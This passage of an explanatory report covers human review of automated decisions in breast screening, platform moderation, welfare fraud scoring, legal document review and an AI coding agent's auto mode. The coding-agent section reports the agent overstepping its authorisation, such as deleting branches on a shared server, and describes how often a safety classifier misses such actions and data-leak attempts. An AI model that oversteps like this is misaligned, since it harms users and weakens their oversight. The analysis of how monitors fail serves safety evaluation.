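But radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations with the same tag, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The difference is a reason for concern because the tag may have made readers less careful, as research on automation bias would predict. However, readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest carelessness. The groups also weren't randomised, so the comparison can't establish that the tag caused the difference.

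Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a version in which nobody reads the "normal" examinations. Reading work fell by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection was 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the real study. These figures leave out any cancers that both the AI and the readers missed, because Eisemann and colleagues had not yet reported follow-up for interval cancers.

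### Live and modelled results in Scotland

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study of 10,889 women at an NHS service in Aberdeen. The study kept the AI's opinion hidden until routine double reading was over. For 1,345 women, the AI suggested a recall and the radiologists had not, so human reviewers checked the images again. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

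GEMINI assessed 17 workflows, but only this extra review ran live. For most of the others, it used the recorded decisions to model what would have happened if the AI had sometimes replaced the second reader.

| Workflow | Status | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of women flagged by the AI | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both see no need for recall | Modelled | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
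| Both together | Part live, part modelled | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The two effects are easier to separate here than in MASAI. Flagging increased both the number of cancers found and the workload. Sorting reduced the workload and, in the model, found exactly the cancers that routine screening had found. It couldn't have found more, because the model used only the original decisions. The first readers in those records also knew that a colleague would read the images after them, and they might read differently if an AI were the only check.

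The headline saving of 31% applies if one person carries out each extra review, but the Aberdeen service used two or three. The saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three.

Running the AI live also exposed problems that would not appear in a tidy data set. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 examinations were of types it could not read. All these women still had two human readers, so the failures did them no harm, but a service that had already reduced its staff would have had to find extra readers quickly. The AI also flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in older data from the same site. Its supplier had recommended recalibrating it before the study, but the service lacked the time and permissions.

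### Readings saved and hours saved

MASAI's 44% refers to readings, which may take up only a small part of a radiologist's working time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme, which examined about 247,000 women in 2024. Assuming one minute per reading and two readings per woman, they estimated that reading took 6.5 full-time years of work, or 9% of the radiologists' total. The radiologists spend the rest of their time on consensus meetings, follow-up tests and patients who come with symptoms.

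Replacing one reader with AI for every woman would halve the readings and reduce the radiologists' work by 4.5%. That may be an overestimate, because Hovda and colleagues rounded up the average measured reading time of 41 seconds to avoid underestimating the work. At 41 seconds, the reduction is closer to 3%.

More recalls could use up the time saved. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, so one extra recall takes as long as 60 readings. In Norway, where 3.2% of women were recalled, the saving would disappear if that rate rose to about 4.9%. Setting up the software, testing it locally and monitoring it would also take time, often from the same scarce specialists.

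Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, AI-supported reading required about 36,900 fewer readings and led to 44 more recalls. At the Norwegian times of about one minute per reading and one hour per recall, it would have saved about 615 hours of reading and added 44 hours of recall work.

In PRAIM, readers spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, so leaving out the 57% tagged "normal" would save only about 43% of the reading time.

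### Trials in which nobody reads the low-risk cases

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI in replacing human reading with AI. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, it used the same AI system, and its AI strategy treated examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial is complete, with results for 31,301 women.

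| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings, but it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls, which allowed an increase of up to 5%. Based on the Norwegian times for reading and recall, the roughly 220 extra recalls would take up about a third of the 660 hours saved on reading.

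AITIC applied both strategies to every examination, so two radiologists also read the 19,917 that the AI had cleared. The radiologists found 11 cancers that the AI strategy would have missed, about one per 1,800 of these examinations. Nine were in examinations that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image.

This design protected the women but limits what the trial can measure. A cancer that only one strategy detected was still treated, so it could not become an interval cancer. The 11 are also a minimum, since they don't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

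A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, had a similar limitation. It compared several strategies on the same women, so radiologists had also read the mammograms in the strategy where the AI worked alone. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, report that the AI alone was non-inferior to double reading but no better.

The UK's EDITH trial, the largest now under way, won't settle the matter either. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, and recruitment has started in Cambridge. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three groups: AI in place of the second reader, AI for triage, and standard double reading. But NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* quotes its clinical director for cancer as promising that a specialist will still see every scan.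 EDITH could show whether MASAI's results hold in another country, which matters because MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

Professional and legal caution may explain why nobody has gone further. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, regard AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may always overrule. Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of such decisions, but think the rules might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. Gommers said that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

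A direct test would randomly assign women with low scores to have one reader or none, and count the interval cancers in each group. It would probably have to be larger than MASAI, because cancer is even rarer among women with low scores than in the whole screening population.

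## Review by exception in moderation, public administration and AI agents

In the live breast screening programmes, at least one person still looked at every image. Social media platforms receive too many posts for that, so software handles most of them and people see only the exceptions. Some welfare offices select which claims to check in a similar way, and some AI coding tools select which of their own actions need approval. Most of the figures come from the organisations that run these systems.

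### From a post to a removal

When someone uploads a video, a classifier typically scores how likely it is to break the platform's rules. If the score is very high, the platform removes the video immediately. If the score is in a middle band, the video is queued for a human moderator. Below that band, the video stays up, and a moderator might see it only if a user reports it. This is the two-threshold rule from the German screening simulation, except that no person signs off on the cases with very high or low scores.

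Platforms can remove a video before anyone has watched it or long after many people have. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026 under the EU's Digital Services Act reporting rules, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 6 million or so removals involved a person. At Pinterest, the median time between a post's creation and the decision to restrict it was 372 days in the second half of 2025.

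*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), the source of the Pinterest figure, compares two sets of records that the Digital Services Act requires. Platforms publish summary reports twice a year and send a public database a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision. The two should agree, but often don't. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions on user content under its terms and conditions, while the database held 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared. So nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence what share of moderation decisions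 a person makes.

The summary reports must also state how accurate the automated systems are. These are some of the platforms' own figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures are consistent with each other because violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. Accuracy is almost useless here because roughly 500 mistakes in a million still rounds to 100% accuracy, even though the classifier misses nearly half the violations.

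Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its system missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, so YouTube probably measured something different from the other platforms. Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a platform has to check a sample of the posts its classifier passed to find the violations it missed.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

Users can appeal a platform's decision. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms and search engines reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome.

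Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only the decisions that people challenged. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. Trujillo and colleagues report that TikTok took about 259 million actions on its own initiative in the same period, so the reversals equal about 2.8% of those actions.

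The 2.8% isn't an error rate either. It leaves out wrongful removals that users didn't complain about, which makes it too low, but it may include complaints about other kinds of decision, such as a refusal to remove a reported post. Successful complaints should account for only some of TikTok's errors, yet the 2.8% is slightly higher than the 2.4% error rate that TikTok's reported precision implies. Either the two figures cover different decisions or the reported precision is too high.

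Reversal rates also depend heavily on who complains. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and on each platform 10,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed complain and win. On one platform, 10,000 users whose posts did break the rules also complain, so the reversal rate is 50%. On the other, 90,000 such users complain, so the rate is 10%, even though the classifiers are equally good. A platform could therefore lower its reversal rate by making it easier to complain.

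YouTube's reversal rate was 9.6%, and Snapchat's was 11.8%. These low rates may reflect better original decisions, more complaints with little merit, or reviewers who are reluctant to overrule the original decision. YouTube also accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that the largest services imposed for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which suggests that it receives many weak complaints or is quick to classify them as unfounded. At the other extreme, the clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5%. A seller might win a complaint by supplying a missing document, so the original removal could have been correct on the evidence available then.

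A user who loses a complaint to a platform can go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially harmful posts that a platform has left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard finds that 85.5% of decided cases across all the largest services went against the platform in the second half. But Maynard counts only about 15,000 such disputes in six months, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints that users had lost, and people who go that far probably have unusually strong cases.

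People who quote reversal rates usually want to know how often removals are wrong, and precision measures this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced global precision figures. Such figures are convincing only if someone independent checks a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

Human review usually gives patients extra protection in medicine, but in a fraud check it can harm the person being checked even if the official decides correctly, because payments may stop during the check.

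From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to help select childcare benefit applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored new applications, and those with the highest scores went to an official. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

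The official had to review the application by hand but received no explanation for its high score, so they had to search the whole file for something wrong.

The authority often applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so it could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The model didn't set this policy, but it influenced which families faced it. A family with the same missing signature but a low score could keep its money because nobody checked its claim.

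The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year. The model was only part of the scandal, since many families came under suspicion in other ways, such as through group investigations of childminding agencies.

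The deferral rule can include the harm that a review does to the person being reviewed. In the earlier example, with a £100 error and a reviewer who was wrong 10% of the time, the threshold was 0.85. If each review also costs the claimant £20 in late rent and borrowing, the threshold falls to 0.65. An office that counts only its own staff costs will review too many people.

### The UK advances model

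New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud risk before it pays them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its official record of the system, describes a classifier trained on labelled examples. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the training data consisted of historical claimant data and fraud referrals. A caseworker reviews each flagged request, and DWP says the model makes no decisions.

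However, the model does determine who has to wait for their payment. By definition, people who ask for an advance need money soon. DWP takes this into account in its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, where it weighs the timeliness of payments alongside the scale of the fraud and the statistical results. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

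An earlier fairness analysis became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP said there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

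Statistical significance doesn't measure how large a disparity is. If DWP scored 500,000 people in each of two groups and flagged 2,500 in one and 2,750 in the other, the difference would be highly significant but amount to one extra person flagged in every 2,000. A large disparity could reflect real differences in fraud, past enforcement that concentrated on one group, or a model that performs worse for that group. To distinguish these explanations, DWP would need to know how often flagged and unflagged people in each group had made false claims.

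The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, visited DWP to look into the role of nationality in the model and saw confidential information about it. It was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier finding of a disparity, because a model can flag foreign nationals more often without using their nationality if it uses other facts that are more common among them, such as a short address history. Removing a sensitive input therefore doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. The public also can't check the assurance, because the evidence behind it is confidential.

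The model's benefits appear modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's most senior official told MPs it had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through staff rejecting about 7,000 requests. Fraud in advances had fallen from a potential £100 million a year to between nothing and £60 million, but most of that reduction came from other controls.

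Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports a more flattering result, that the model is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims. The proportion of flagged people who are genuine still depends on how common fraud is. At the top of DWP's range, £60 million of fraud would be 7.5% of the money advanced. If the same share of requests were fraudulent and a flagged request were three times as likely to be fraudulent as a random one, more than three quarters of the people flagged would be genuine. With less fraud, that proportion would be higher. This calculation is rough, since fraudulent requests may be larger than average, but the savings figure doesn't account for the delay to genuine claimants.

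DWP's range is wide because it lacks data. According to the *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) by the NAO, the government's spending watchdog, sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. But DWP told MPs in a letter that it had no formal programme of random checks for advances, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Without random checks, DWP has to estimate any fraud beyond the cases it catches.

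### Asking a person before an AI agent acts

An AI coding agent writes and runs commands on a user's computer. Most are harmless, but some can delete data or publish private code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

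Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts actions:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check.
2. Edits to files inside the user's project also run, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
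4. If it flags an action, the classifier examines it again with more careful reasoning and either allows or blocks it.
5. After a block, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and calls in the user.

In auto mode, the classifier decides doubtful cases itself, whereas a deferral system would send each one to a person. A person usually hears about a case only if the agent asks or keeps getting blocked. Anthropic measures the time between interruptions rather than the share of actions that still reach a person. Its *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, and many of those sessions probably never involve the user.

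False alarms alone would rarely trigger the last step. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from Anthropic's own staff, and the company treats this as the false alarm rate. At that rate, a session would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 harmless actions.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of software development), and it deleted branches on a shared server.

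| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the quick check correctly flagged. Of every 100 overeager actions, the quick check misses about seven, and the careful check wrongly clears another ten. Those ten would be good candidates for human review, but to see them, the user would also have to look at every false alarm from the quick check, which flags 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions.

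With 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this. Users know best what they meant, so a short question about the intended scope could be more useful than a request to approve a line of code.

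Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on how well human reviewers do. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. But few people seem to do that. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they engage more when asked about the direction of the work. But they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

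An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

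| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the tired testers had also reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were working in a test environment and would probably have been more careful with their own projects. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, which may be easier for a classifier to judge than the disputes about consent that cause most of its misses on overeager actions. In addition, Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute entirely to the test conditions.

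Its evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and the harm was graded by a model rather than a person.

In practice, the alternative to auto mode is often no review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with checks switched off. When people get more prompts than they are willing to review, they stop paying attention even to the ones that matter. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

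### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

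Article 22 is harder to apply when software only chooses whom to investigate. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that in practice determines whose payments stop might count as an automated decision, even if an official later reviews the file. But the ruling concerned credit, and whether it applied to a fraud score would depend on how much the score determined the outcome.

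Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Builders must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. After a postponement in 2026, these duties are due to apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

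An official who sees a risk score with no explanation, as in the Dutch case, would struggle to meet this standard. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. An organisation could train reviewers about automation bias and give them a button to overrule the system, and they might still approve nearly everything. It would have to test them on cases with known answers to find out how many errors they catch.

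Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires human involvement in handling complaints, rather than in approving each removal. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

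Platforms could staff human review of complaints on this scale, but each review would be brief. At one minute each, TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in six months would take about 257,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 300 people. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and has since cut that workforce significantly. A minute may be enough for a short video that plainly breaks no rule, but not for a dispute about satire in a language the reviewer only partly understands. The complaints rule also doesn't help users who never complain, and it lets platforms automate every first decision.

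## Errors among the cases nobody reviews

A platform learns of some wrongful removals through complaints, but nobody complains about a miscoded injury report. The office with 100,000 reports a year gets human labels only for the 10,000 its reviewers read, the ones the classifier was least sure about. The classifier would have miscoded 30% of those. It miscodes 2.2% of the other 90,000, but the office can't calculate that rate because it has no human labels for them.

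### Labels only where the classifier was unsure

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court doesn't learn whether they would have failed to return, and the defendants who are released aren't a random sample. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

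A model trained on such data answers a narrower question than the one its users ask. With $Y$ as the outcome, $X$ as the recorded features and $D=1$ for cases with a label, it learns

$$P(Y\mid X,\,D=1)\quad\text{instead of}\quad P(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose 400 of the office's 2,000 unseen errors are injuries on electric scooters, which the classifier codes as motorcycle injuries with 99% confidence. They are all above the cutoff, so no reviewer corrects them. At the end of the year, the office retrains the classifier on the 10,000 reviewed reports, and the manager sees its accuracy on borderline reports rise, say from 70% to 80%. But the new training data contain no scooter report with the right code, so next year's scooter reports will probably get the same wrong code. If the office also trains on the answers it accepted without review, it adds 400 wrong labels that reinforce the mistake.

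The usual correction for a skewed sample is to weight each labelled case by one over its chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that this fails when some cases have no chance of getting one. The scooter reports would need a weight of one over zero. Learning to defer doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires knowing how accurate the person and the machine are on the cases without labels.

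De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels where the experts nearly always agree. They tested this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome (whether the child was placed outside the home within two years) was known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. The method records "no placement" for the kinds of calls that staff would investigate less than 5% of the time. This made little difference on the real data, which contained few such calls. In a partly artificial version of the data, where the experts' confident decisions were correct by construction, the model trained only on investigated calls performed badly on the rest, and its results on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

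An office can't use the same method on a classifier's confident answers, because it is trying to find out whether those answers are right.

Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. Researchers then count the defendants the model rates riskiest as detained until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the model's failure rate with that judge's. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of New York City bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes, and reports more accurate predictions.

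Contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases people whom every judge detained. Similarly, if one team of coders reviewed the least certain 20% of reports, the office could check what it would have missed by reviewing only the least certain 10%, but it would learn nothing about the remaining 80%.

### Tested patients and untested ones

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which partly labelled data can yield an exact answer instead of a range. Whether a case gets a label must depend only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting one. A confidence cutoff meets the first condition but not the second. When people choose which cases to label, the first condition can fail too.

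Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, give an example from emergency medicine. They trained three models to predict who would need a stent or bypass, using electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiovascular events within 30 days among untested patients. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the outcomes differ, but scores below 0.5 mean that the models tended to rank untested patients who had an event below those who didn't.

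Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Suppose 5% of patients have a heart problem that doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, symptoms or blood results lead them to test 90% of patients with the hidden problem, but they test only 10% of the others. The hidden problem then affects 32% of tested patients with a normal ECG but only 5% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns that a normal ECG is a warning sign, although only about 0.6% of untested patients with a normal ECG have the hidden problem.

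Models trained on heart attacks that show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

The injury office could create a similar problem by retraining on reports that employers had asked it to correct. Employers know things that aren't in the report, so their choice of which reports to challenge could distort the pattern the model learns, and collecting more labels this way wouldn't fix that.

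### What an audit of 900 reports can find

A random audit meets both conditions. If the office draws 900 of the 90,000 unreviewed reports at random and has people code them, it should find about 20 errors. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.022\times 0.978}{900}}\approx 0.0096,$$

so the estimate is 2.2%, give or take one percentage point. In numbers of reports, that is anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,900 errors. Halving the margin would take four times as many reports.

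About four of the 20 errors would be scooter injuries, and the chance that the audit would include none is only 2%. Someone may notice the pattern in four identical mistakes. The office could then search its records for "scooter" and correct the rest.

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in 900 reports is $(1-p)^{900}$. This falls to 5% at $p=0.33\%$, so an audit that finds none is still compatible with up to about 300 errors.

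Rare, serious errors are even harder to detect. Suppose nine of the 90,000 reports contain serious errors, such as a chemical exposure coded as a rash. Each report has a 1% chance of selection, so the audit has a 9% chance of including at least one of the nine. For a 95% chance, the office would have to read about 25,500 reports, two and a half times its whole review budget. A random audit of realistic size can estimate how often the classifier is wrong, but it can't rule out serious errors among the unreviewed reports.

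The auditors make mistakes too. If they miscode 2% of the reports that the classifier got right, they will disagree with it on about 18 of those as well as on the 20 real errors. Counting every disagreement as a classifier error would give an error rate of 4.2%, nearly double the true rate. A second reader can settle the 38 disagreements with little extra work. To limit automation bias, the auditors should choose their own code before they see the classifier's.

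### Rescreening negative smears

US rules require a check like this in cervical screening. Laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the smears their screeners called negative. The sample is random but must include some smears from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced colleague does the second reading, and the original screener shouldn't know which slides will get one. The laboratory must finish the second reading before reporting the results, so patients whose slides are in the sample benefit directly. Interval cancers also reveal screening misses, but only after the tumour has grown.

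When a laboratory rechecks a random 10% of its negative smears, most of the missed cases are in the other 90%. Suppose a laboratory calls 50,000 smears negative in a year, and 100 of them contain abnormal cells. The random 10% would include about ten of these. If the second reader spots 70% of them, the check catches seven, and 93 patients get a false all-clear. The check could also identify a careless screener, but with five screeners, the seven misses average between one and two each, which is very little evidence for judging any of them.

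The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, quotes a failure rate of about 28% to 41% for one-time Pap smears in developed countries. That rate covers the whole test, including errors in collecting the sample, so it doesn't measure how well rescreening works. If the abnormal cells never reached the slide, a second reading can't find them. An audit of injury reports has the same limit, since an auditor can't recover a fact the employer left out.

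### Sampling the discard pile in lawsuits

In US civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents, often after a search through hundreds of thousands of emails. Lawyers use the term "null set" for the documents that a search or review rejects. The elusion rate is the share of these documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it by having people read a random sample of the null set.

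In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a dispute about drug prices, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found such a test reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires about 2,400 documents from a large collection.

A 2023 patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows what such a sample can miss. Favro, the court-appointed special master, had to decide whether Deal Genius should search further. The company had sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the null set's later total of 662,502 documents would include about 530 missed ones. But because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere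 from about 70 to 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which returned 28 documents. All 28 were relevant, but the sample had included none of them. Favro therefore questioned the test's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. The order seems sensible, but the absence of those documents is weak evidence against the sample. The sample contained about one document in 250, so it had an 89% chance of including none of the 28 even if Deal Genius had done everything correctly.

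Favro's other, more serious concern is that the null set appeared to include a huge number of emails that were never within the scope of the case, partly because the company had collected the entire mailboxes of two people. Such emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. If they made up half of the null set, removing them would double the rate.

The elusion rate also doesn't account for how many relevant documents the search found. If it missed 500, a search that found 5,000 caught 91% of the relevant documents, while one that found 50 caught 9%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. JD Supra's *There is no one size fits all sample* criticises the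 habit of using 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2% to 5% whatever the data. A two-point margin is too wide to distinguish an elusion rate of 0.05% from one of 0.3%, a difference of more than 1,600 documents in the Deal Genius case.

Sampling the null set, the documents that reviewers rejected, cannot find errors among documents excluded before the review began. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in a case where both sides had agreed to sample the null set. The plaintiffs also wanted a late check of the documents excluded earlier. The court refused, on the condition that the parties sampled those documents when they were excluded. The same limit applied in the Astronomaly galaxy search, where no audit of the ranked images could have found the gravitational lenses that the catalogue rules had already removed.

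### Audits that look harder where errors are likely

Reviewers in a random audit mostly check answers that are correct. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) presents a method that selects uncertain cases more often and corrects for this by weighting. For example, an error in a report that had a one in 60 chance of selection counts as 60 errors.

Suppose the office ranks the 90,000 unreviewed reports by confidence. The 30,000 with the lowest confidence contain 1,600 errors, and the other 60,000 contain only the 400 scooter errors.

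| Confidence | Reports | Audited | Errors found, on average | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30,000 | 500 | 26.7 | 60 | 1,600 |
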